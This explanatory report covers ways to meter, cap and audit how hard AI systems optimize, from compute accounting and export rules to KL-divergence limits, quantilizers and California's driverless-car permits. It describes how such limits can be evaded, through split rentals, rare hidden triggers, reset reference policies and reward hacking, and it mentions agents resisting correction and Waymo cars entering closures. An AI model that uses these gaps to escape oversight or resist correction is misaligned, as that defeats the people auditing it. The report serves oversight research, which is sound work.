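Each request needs *W*/*n* + *K* of traffic per token, where *W* is the size of the weights, *n* is the number of requests that the chip serves together, and *K* is the size of the stored text record for one request. If *W* is 8 gigabytes and *K* is 0.25 gigabytes, a request served alone needs 8.25 gigabytes per token. A request that shares the chip with 31 others needs 8/32 + 0.25 = 0.5 gigabytes, which is 16.5 times less.

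Aun and colleagues use this to prove that no meter for individual requests can have three desirable properties at once. Its readings should add up to the total, each reading should be independent of other customers' traffic, and the total should match the resources the operator used. If an operator serves 32 identical requests together on one day and one after another on the next, a meter with the first two properties must show the same total for both days, although the second day took 16.5 times as much memory traffic. A provider that charges a flat price per token gives up the third property.

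Aun and colleagues tested a small server with three Nvidia workstation chips and used the results to simulate a service with many customers. Under a flat token count, the service mispriced its customers by a factor of 7.36. The researchers then converted every request into a standard unit, the work of producing one token with a particular small model under fixed conditions. This reduced the factor to 2.39, and correcting for how many requests had shared the chips reduced it to 1.06. The exact figures would differ at a large data centre, but they suggest that one customer could use several times the resources of another with the same token count.

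The final correction needs a record of how many requests the chip was serving at each moment, which only the operator's software can write. A more accurate meter therefore makes the auditor rely more on the provider. The problem is smaller for a limit in FLOP, because sharing a chip changes memory traffic, time and energy much more than the number of arithmetic operations. For such a limit, the auditor mainly needs the token count, the length of the text and the size of the model, which leading providers often keep secret.

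### Adding up a customer's compute

A cloud provider that rents out whole chips may never see a token, but it knows which customer had which chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose using these records to calculate each customer's compute:

compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the customer's programs achieve. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% utilization for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

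10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate the customer would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. If the provider can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default value or estimating it from power use. A customer who reached 60% utilization when the default was 40% would have used 1.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50% more than reported.

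Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider gather its chip allocation logs and billing records, calculate the total for each customer and check the sum of these totals against all the chip-hours it billed. It would report twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as new, fairly intrusive and of medium effectiveness, and admit that most of their proposals require some trust in documents that a company could falsify.

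An auditor could make falsification harder by accounting for every chip, including those that no customer was billed for. A provider with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If bills cover 6 million and maintenance and idle time cover another 500,000, 700,000 are unaccounted for, enough to run about 970 chips for the whole month. A power meter could help show whether those chips were working. The auditor would also have to confirm that the chips exist. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors.

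A customer can also stay below a limit by dividing the work among providers. If the customer in the example rented 200 chips from each of five providers, each provider would report about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a month, and all five reports could be accurate. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud providers to share information about customers' use, as US financial institutions do to detect fraud. The providers would need to identify customers in the same way and trace who owns them, because otherwise five subsidiaries of one company would look like five small customers. A regulator could add up the reports itself, but only those from providers in its jurisdiction.

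### The US rule on remote access to chips

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, US export rules didn't directly regulate cloud access. A company in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in another country. A new BIS rule applies to such rentals. It took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the central test. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The test also covers linked data centres, including those connected only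 digitally.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example would also exceed it, with a total TPP of 16 million, if their speed referred to 16-bit numbers.

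The rule thus limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not the total over a year. This makes it easier to check, because an auditor can multiply the number of chips by a published figure and ignore utilization. But a company with 750 H100s would stay under the threshold and, at 40% utilization, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months.

Chip sellers are responsible for much of the checking. BIS expects a seller to find out how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can therefore put pressure on a data centre abroad without inspecting it, because a centre that keeps its customers secret may be unable to buy chips.

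The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. A foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using them to provide this much access to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for these companies.

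The rule has several gaps. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A company might rent 500 H100s at each of three unconnected sites. If no site had other customers of this type, each would be under the threshold, and its operator might not know about the other two. Running one job across all three could count as linking them, but running separate jobs probably wouldn't. A front company with well-hidden owners could also pass the seller's checks.

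The rule also exempts computing that a customer uses only for certain commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. The company relying on the exemption has to file a notice with BIS. This is a scope limit, and checking it would require evidence about what ran on the chips, not just a count of them.

BIS may also have to defend its authority to enforce the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. It now maintains that a rule from 2023 already covered chips for a data centre whose main user is one of these companies. A data-centre operator could argue in court that it had relied on the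 old advice.

### How a fixed spending cap loosens

For many customers, the simplest way to limit an agent is to limit its budget. Anthropic, for example, lets a customer set a spending limit for each workspace. But the work a given sum buys has grown very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

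At this rate, an agent's budget that paid for one attempt at a hard problem would pay for 13 equally good attempts a year later and 169 after two years, so an unchanged budget would permit 169 times as much search. To keep the amount of search constant, the owner would have to cut the budget by about 19% every month, and a cap of $1,000 would fall to $77 after one year and about $6 after two.

Epoch AI estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, it looked for the cheapest model that could reach it, counting both the number of tokens used and the price per token. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Even the slower rate amounts to an almost fivefold drop each year. *The Price of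 Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the measure, the task and the level of performance.

These benchmarks may also overstate the gain in useful work, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. A customer gets the full saving only by switching whenever a cheaper suitable model appears. If an agent stays with the same model, a spending cap allows more use only when the provider lowers that model's price.

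A falling price doesn't mean that compute has fallen by the same amount. The two are related as follows:

price of a result = operations needed × price per operation

The price per operation includes chips, electricity and the provider's profit. If that price fell and nothing else changed, a dollar cap would allow a longer search but a FLOP cap would not. If models needed fewer operations for the same result, both caps would allow more attempts, because each attempt would use less of either budget.

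Epoch AI's figure doesn't show how much of the fall in price comes from cheaper computation, fewer operations or lower profit margins. By its estimate, the price of computation fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. If that rate still held and margins were constant, the number of operations would have to fall almost ninefold a year to account for the rest. But margins probably aren't constant. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats the researchers' suggestion that a company with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. Some of the fall in price would then come from lower profits, with no saving in compute.

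Caps on compute therefore also need revision, though perhaps less often. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold a year on the hardest benchmarks, and warns that mechanisms that identify powerful systems by their compute use will become easier to evade. For a single agent, the owner could avoid much of the drift by capping the tokens used per task, including reasoning tokens, for a named model version. A price cut wouldn't change that limit. When moving the agent to a new model, the owner could run a sample of ordinary tasks on both versions and use the results to set a new cap.

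## How far a model has moved from a reference policy

Token counts and electricity meters measure how much work a system does. The other proxy for how hard a system optimizes is how far its behaviour has moved from an agreed reference policy, such as an earlier model with a good record. If an agent books gym classes much as a careful assistant would, it is unlikely to cancel a stranger's reservation, however many tokens it uses.

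The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt *x*, it is:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the deployed policy, π₀ is the reference, and the sum runs over every possible response *y*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Suppose the reference probes a booking system for flaws in 1% of cases and the deployed agent does so in 50%. The divergence is 0.5 log(50) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.64, so an agreement has to state the direction. In the direction shown, the divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something the reference never does. For many prompts, the auditor averages the divergence across them.

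Developers already use this measure in training. After a base model has learned to predict text, they often adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes answers with a high reward, or score, more likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write a common form of the objective as:

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

A smaller η increases the penalty for departing from the base model, but a policy can still move any distance if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, point out that DAPO, a widely adopted training method, has no KL term. An auditor therefore can't assume that anything kept a model close to its starting point.

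### How far a simple search goes

The easiest kind of optimization to analyse is best-of-*N* sampling, in which software draws *N* answers from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a known limit on how far this moves the policy:

KL ≤ log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

The formula can be derived by placing each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the share of the reference's answers that score lower. If there are no ties, a single answer drawn from the reference is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and the best of *N* falls at position *u* with density *N**u*ᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of that density is log *N* + (*N* − 1) log *u*. The formula is the average of this logarithm for the winning answer, whose average log *u* is −1/*N*.

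The limit is about 1.84 nats for *N* = 16 and 5.91 nats for *N* = 1,000. The larger search takes over 60 times as much computing but moves the policy only about three times as far. Doubling the number of samples doubles the computing but, for a large *N*, adds only about 0.69 nats. The same system can therefore be well within a cap on divergence but far over a cap on compute, or the reverse, depending on where the caps are set.

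A small divergence also limits how much the average result can change. For any score between 0 and *R*, the averages under the two policies can differ by at most *R*√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of the range. The same limit applies to harm, but a tenth of the worst possible harm could still be a disaster. At 1.84 nats, the limit is 96% of the range, so it rules out almost nothing.

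### The argument for stopping early

People limit optimization because the score is usually only a proxy for what they want. Aminian and colleagues describe how best-of-*N* sampling can do worse on the true goal as *N* grows, because the search increasingly finds answers that the scoring model has overrated. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference.

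*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, the training data are only a sample of the world, and developers stop training before it reaches the best solution. The objective also imperfectly states what the developer wants. Some gap between the score and the goal is therefore unavoidable, and Goodhart's law applies: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

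If very large errors in the score are rarer than very large real successes, the highest-scoring models will mostly be good, and harder optimization will continue to help. If very large errors are more common, the score will overrate most of the highest-scoring models, and beyond some point more optimization will make the true result worse. To know that point in advance, a developer would need a mathematical description of the true goal, but the developer used a proxy because they didn't have one.

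Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They suggest that developers stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain level. They consider this urgent for agents because an agent that resists correction may score higher than one that accepts it, which would make a mistake hard to reverse.

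The mathematical results behind the argument cover particular families of probability distributions, and the paper calls the harmful case a "plausible default", which is weaker than a proof. A developer could test the model on real tasks during training and stop when performance falls. This would catch visible, reversible failures, but not a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious damage. The greater difficulty is that the argument supports having a limit but doesn't provide a number, because nobody can say how large the safety margin should be without knowing where the turning point is.

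### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which puts a numerical limit on optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts with a base policy γ, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under γ. With *q* = 1 it copies the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero its choice approaches the best action that the base policy might ever take.

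The guarantee takes two steps. Because the actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*, the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. So for every action *a*:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* causes, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

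Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy, or 100 times when *q* = 0.01. If a human assistant would cancel a stranger's reservation once in 100,000 bookings, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000. The inequality holds for every *c*, so nobody has to list or measure the possible harms. But if the base policy does the harmful thing once in 50 bookings, the limit is above 100% and offers no protection.

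Best-of-*N* sampling has a similar guarantee, with *N* in place of 1/*q*. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its probability in a single draw. So taking the best of 100 answers multiplies expected harm by at most 100. An auditor who trusts the reference policy could check such a limit by confirming how many answers the software draws, without calculating any divergence.

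The guarantee depends on what the base policy's ordinary actions do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true result into the stated reward and an unstated part, and requires only that the base policy's unstated part is acceptable on average. If the unstated part can include unlimited benefits as well as harms, the guarantee disappears. The base policy's great benefits could offset its great harms on average, while the quantilizer keeps the harmful actions and discards the good ones. Copying the base policy is then the only approach with a guaranteed minimum result.

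Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated reward was misleading. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop. Systems that maximized the stated reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the intended goal. Quantilizers with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The experiments were small, and the quantilizers only approximated the mathematical version.

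Repetition is a larger problem for agents. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with *q* = 0.01, each decision can be 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so a plan of three decisions can be a million times as likely. An office agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. To keep the factor at 100, it would have to rank and sample whole plans, which is much harder because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

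### What an average can hide

A quantilizer limits the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for every action. A cap on average KL divergence has no such limit, so it can miss rare but extreme behaviour. Suppose a model matches its reference on all but one prompt in a million. On that prompt, it always takes a harmful action to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million. The divergence on that prompt is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, but its contribution to the average is:

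0.000001 × 13.8 ≈ 0.000014 nats

If the agreed cap were 0.01 nats, the model could behave this way on about 720 prompts in every million. A ratio cap of 100 would rule this out on every prompt, because the model could take the harmful action at most once in 10,000 tries.

Random sampling would also find the problem slowly. An auditor would need to sample about three million ordinary queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, and would then have to recognise it as harmful. Meanwhile, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers daily.

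A ratio cap is stricter but no easier to verify for a whole model, since it covers every possible prompt. Checking a single answer is easier, because a server with access to both models could calculate the ratio before sending the answer and hold it back if the ratio was too high. The parties would have to decide whether the cap applied to each token or to the whole answer, because the token ratios multiply. If every token in a 500-token answer is 1.05 times as likely as under the reference, the whole answer is about 40 billion times as likely.

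### What the auditor has to obtain

To estimate the divergence, the auditor has the deployed model answer a set of prompts. For each answer, the auditor adds up the log-probabilities that the deployed model gives to the tokens and subtracts the reference model's total for the same tokens. The estimate is the average of these differences over all the answers. The method requires the reference model, both models' token probabilities and a suitable set of prompts.

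The reference is often the hardest of these to get. Liu and colleagues assume that the auditor has the model's checkpoint, or saved copy, from before the relevant training, or something very close to it. That assumption is reasonable when a company builds on a published model. A company that trains its own base model would have to hand over the checkpoint or let the auditor query it. The auditor would also need proof that the checkpoint was the agreed reference, such as a hash of its weights that an outsider recorded when the limit took effect.

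Text alone is a poor substitute for probabilities, because an answer doesn't show how likely either model was to produce it. The company may also pick the best of 1,000 answers from a model that has passed the audit, in which case what customers receive can be up to 5.91 nats away from what the auditor measured. The audit therefore has to cover the whole service, including any software that filters or ranks answers.

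Liu and colleagues tested whether such a comparison can reveal if a developer used particular problems in reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each problem several times before and after training, then compared its success rates and token probabilities. In about 80% of pairs containing one problem from the training set and one from outside it, the method ranked the training problem higher. It worked less well when the base model could already solve the problem, because training had changed little. An auditor can therefore measure the effects of training this way, but only on the prompts they test.

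The choice of prompts therefore matters. Suppose all the harmful cases involve requests to change another person's records, and such requests make up one in 10,000 prompts. Within that group, the one-in-a-million problem occurs once in 100 prompts, so about 300 queries give a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor could also replay recorded runs from just before a risky decision, as Anthropic did after its sandbox incidents, and compare the two models at that point. Both methods require the auditor to have a good idea of which prompts or decisions to test.

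### When an auditor has to search almost everywhere

Without any such idea, the search can be extremely long, even for an auditor with excellent access. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (June 2026) proved a lower limit on the number of queries an auditor needs to work out which of *M* possible policies the developer has deployed. Their auditor can pick any situation and learn the exact probability of every action there.

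The result depends on three assumptions. First, all *M* policies earn nearly the highest possible reward, so performance doesn't distinguish them. Second, their overall behaviour differs enough to count as different. Third, in any one situation, at most *b* of the policies do anything unusual, and the rest respond the same way.

The simplest case is a building with *M* corridors. Each policy behaves normally in all but one of them, and each has a different corridor where it acts unusually, so *b* = 1. A query about a corridor either identifies the policy or rules out one candidate. After *n* queries, the auditor has covered at most *nb* candidates and can only guess among the others, which gives:

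chance of success ≤ (*nb* + 1) / *M*

With 1,024 corridors, an auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success, even though 10 bits are enough to specify which of the 1,024 policies is in use. With 20 bits, there would be about a million policies, and the auditor would need more than 940,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of bits, which explains the paper's title.

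The one-in-a-million model fits this pattern if its bad prompt is equally likely to be any of a million prompts. Random sampling then needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who sees exact probabilities and never repeats a prompt still needs about 950,000 queries for the same chance.

Having many possible policies isn't enough to make auditing hard. Shihab and colleagues also consider a robot that crosses an 8-by-8 grid by one of 3,432 equally short routes. The auditor asks for the first move, follows it, asks for the next, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. Each answer rules out many routes, so the third assumption fails. The theorem therefore applies mainly to hidden triggers and similar rare behaviour, and Shihab and colleagues built the corridor example to isolate the difficulty of finding them. The theorem also doesn't cover auditors who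 can inspect the model's internal workings, which may let them find a trigger faster.

Auditors who see only the actions a policy happens to take must search even longer. Suppose there are 1,024 possible triggers, and the policy normally chooses a certain action 50% of the time but 52% of the time at the real trigger. The auditor then needs on the order of 2.6 million observations to find it. If the rate at the trigger is 58%, the auditor needs about 160,000.

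Shihab and colleagues show that a trusted reference can remove the difficulty. They subtract from each policy's reward a penalty proportional to its distance from the reference. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. In a 6-by-6 grid with 252 shortest routes, a small penalty left 16 routes nearly optimal, and a penalty five times as large left only the reference route.

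This works only if the reference is already optimal, in which case the developer had little reason to train a new policy. If the reference falls short of the best possible reward, a policy can move away from it and offset the penalty with higher reward. The auditor must also know that the deployed policy is nearly optimal under the penalised objective, which depends on how well the developer's training worked.

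### Certificates from training logs

Developers could also use records they make during training to prove a limit on divergence. A full record would be very large, because a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it produces one. In *Train What You Deploy* (September 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues worked out what a partial record can prove. They trained a coding agent and recorded, for each token, the probabilities that two versions of the model gave to the chosen token and to some of the most likely alternatives.

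Their method treats all the unrecorded tokens as a single token called "other" and calculates the total variation distance *D* from this shorter list. The true distance lies within these limits:

*D* ≤ true distance ≤ *D* + min(*m*, *n*)

The two versions of the model give the unrecorded tokens total probabilities of *m* and *n*. For example, suppose the old version gives 70% to one token, 25% to another and 5% to the rest, while the new version gives 66%, 28% and 6%. Then *D* is half of 4 + 3 + 1 percentage points, or 0.04. The true distance is between 0.04 and 0.09, because the probabilities may have shifted among the unrecorded tokens. The new version certainly meets a cap of 0.1 and breaks a cap of 0.03, but the log would have to include more tokens to show whether it meets a cap of 0.05.

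A log that omits some tokens cannot certify an upper bound on KL divergence without further information. An unrecorded token might have a probability of 5% in the old version and almost zero in the new one, which could make the divergence from old to new arbitrarily large without changing the log. Total variation is easier to certify but more permissive. With a cap of 0.1, a policy may do something one time in ten that the reference would never do, whereas any finite KL cap would forbid it. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation a much worse safety constraint for this reason.

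Li and colleagues also gave each session a total budget of 0.5, shared among its tokens. They trained two models for 350 steps each. More than 99% of the records were complete, and about 85% of the checks gave a definite answer within the limit of 512 recorded alternatives. About 90% of the sessions stayed within the budget, but a total of 0.5 would still allow the two versions to give different responses up to half the time.

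The budget is also a guarantee only if it holds for almost every session the model could produce, and the researchers checked only those that occurred. The certificates allow for small numerical errors, but the developer itself states how large the allowance is. The developer's software also writes the logs, so an outsider has the same problem as with the office agent's own log. Recalculating a sample of the probabilities from saved checkpoints would be a good test.

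### Moving the reference

Each of these certificates compares the current model with the version that produced the latest training data. A certificate can show that one update was small, but not how far the model has moved since training began. The same problem arises whenever a developer replaces the reference during training.

There are good technical reasons to do so. In a November 2026 study of fixed references, Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least about one time in six. Ordinary reinforcement learning could still make that answer exponentially rare while the average reward rose, and recovery could then take exponentially long. A KL penalty towards the base model didn't prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to let the policy reach the best answer was also too weak to stop the early decline.

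Their solution is to repeatedly reset the reference to the latest version of the model, with a strong penalty between resets. Each stage makes only a small improvement, but together the stages can reach the best possible policy. They prove this for a simplified class of models. They also show that several known training methods work this way, including some behind the Kimi models, where the reset is implicit.

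Resetting the reference policy can make a limit on movement away from it almost useless to an auditor. Suppose an agent initially probes for flaws in 1% of cases and is allowed to move at most 0.1 nats from its current reference. If the developer resets the reference after each stage and the agent uses the full allowance every time, the following happens.

| Stage | Share of cases with probing | Distance from latest reference (nats) | Distance from original reference (nats) |
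|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.1 | 4.4 |

The developer could truthfully report a divergence of 0.1 nats at every stage. The reports would add up to only 0.6 nats, although the true divergence from start to finish is 4.4. The sum of the steps isn't an upper limit on the total because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

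Total variation does satisfy the rule, so an auditor could safely add up certificates like those of Li and colleagues if they covered the same prompts. But the distance cannot exceed 1, so after 100 updates of 0.01 each, the summed bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. It is better to keep the original reference and measure the current model directly against it, at every reset and again before release. The developer can then reset the training reference as often as it likes, because the limit is measured from a model that never changes.

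### A reference that isn't good enough

A small distance is reassuring only if the reference is safe. Cohen and colleagues examine the common case where the reference is a model trained to imitate people the developer trusts. Suppose these people would never delete a client's files, but the training data doesn't rule it out, so the imitation gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from the people to the imitation is about 0.001 nats. If an agent behaves exactly like the imitation, the divergence from the agent to the imitation is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite because the agent sometimes deletes files and the people never would.

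The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen people in a situation must allow for many ways they might behave, especially simple ones. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this by waiting for something that has never happened before and then pursuing its reward almost without restraint. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's KL divergence from the imitator can remain small under this strategy. The divergence depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal, and it grows extremely slowly as the imitator is trained on more data.

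The proof concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build. To see whether anything similar happens in real systems, the researchers used reinforcement learning on a language model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the base version of the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The trained model did exploit the fact that the base model rarely rules out simple behaviour. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

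*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to the reference also limits the resulting policy's performance if neither the reference nor the proxy reward is good enough. A developer in that position will want a looser cap or a newer reference. If the reference changes, an auditor should test the new one as carefully as the deployed model. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, any harm that the tests miss in the reference could become 100 times as common.

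Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the trusted people would do. It would no longer have to spread probability over actions just because it can't rule them out, so an agent would have less to exploit. They show that this would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

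## California's limits on where driverless cars may drive

It is much easier to see where a car is than to measure how far a language model has moved from a reference policy. California's permits for driverless cars rely on this by restricting each company to particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, a scope limit that engineers call the operational design domain. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles enforced a scope limit on an AI system that already served the public, barring the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure.

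### What a permit restricts

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the operational design domain as the conditions for which a company specifically designed its driving system. These can include the weather, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The company proposes its own domain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the agency adopted in April 2026, the company must certify that it designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. It must also list the conditions its cars can't handle and describe how they react, for example by pulling over.

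Before applying, a maker of ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. It also submits a description of its safety case, a structured argument that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. Whoever completes these documents signs them under penalty of perjury.

The approved domains differ greatly. In the table, the entries for Mercedes-Benz and Nuro come from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). The entry for Waymo comes from the company's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which sets out the domain the DMV approved in November 2025.

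| Company | Roads and places | Hours | Speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four urban areas, plus two interstate routes | Daytime | 40 mph | Not in heavy fog, smoke or dust, snowstorms or floods |
| Nuro | San Mateo and Santa Clara counties | All | 25–35 mph | Fair weather, light rain, light to moderate fog |
| Waymo | All road types in mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | All | All speed limits | Everything except widespread snow or ice on the road |

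A company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a road type, an area, a car model or hours of operation, removes a listed restriction, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. For an ordinary car, the company must first drive another 25,000 test miles.

Two other agencies also regulate driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service, but a company needs the DMV's permit first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversees recalls nationwide.

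The DMV can narrow, suspend or revoke a permit it has issued. It must normally give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone could suffer a severe injury before the agency can finish an investigation. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

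### What companies must report

Companies with a deployment permit must report collisions to the DMV. Every quarter they must also report the miles their cars drove, the times a car got stuck, and certain system failures. Each car must carry a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years. Deployment permits once required no crash reports, according to an older summary from SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

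These routine reports would probably miss a car that drove through a closed lane and left without hitting anything or getting stuck, so the DMV depends on other people to notice these incidents. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice listing the car's license plate, the time, the place and the alleged violation. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

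The DMV can also demand information after a credible report from the public, including one on a public website. It may ask for video, coordinates, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. A witness can therefore start an inquiry without access to the company's records, but the DMV still needs those records to find out how often the same thing has happened without a witness.

### The freeway order of November 2026

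Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A federal recall report lists six incursions in the Phoenix area in April and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May (The Washington Times, 2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger, filmed part of one ride. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he describes the car accelerating to about 70 mph in the construction lane while police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

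On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so officers could clear debris. These dates come from a DMV spokesperson quoted in Kelety's (2026) Associated Press article, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

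Highway patrol officers noticed the second incident first, since they had to block the car with their own vehicles. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that passengers in another car filmed the incident and that the video drew more than 3.3 million views. The patrol had not yet been in touch with Waymo about it, so the evidence didn't depend on the company. The DMV's public statements about the Burlingame closure did not identify who had reported the cars.

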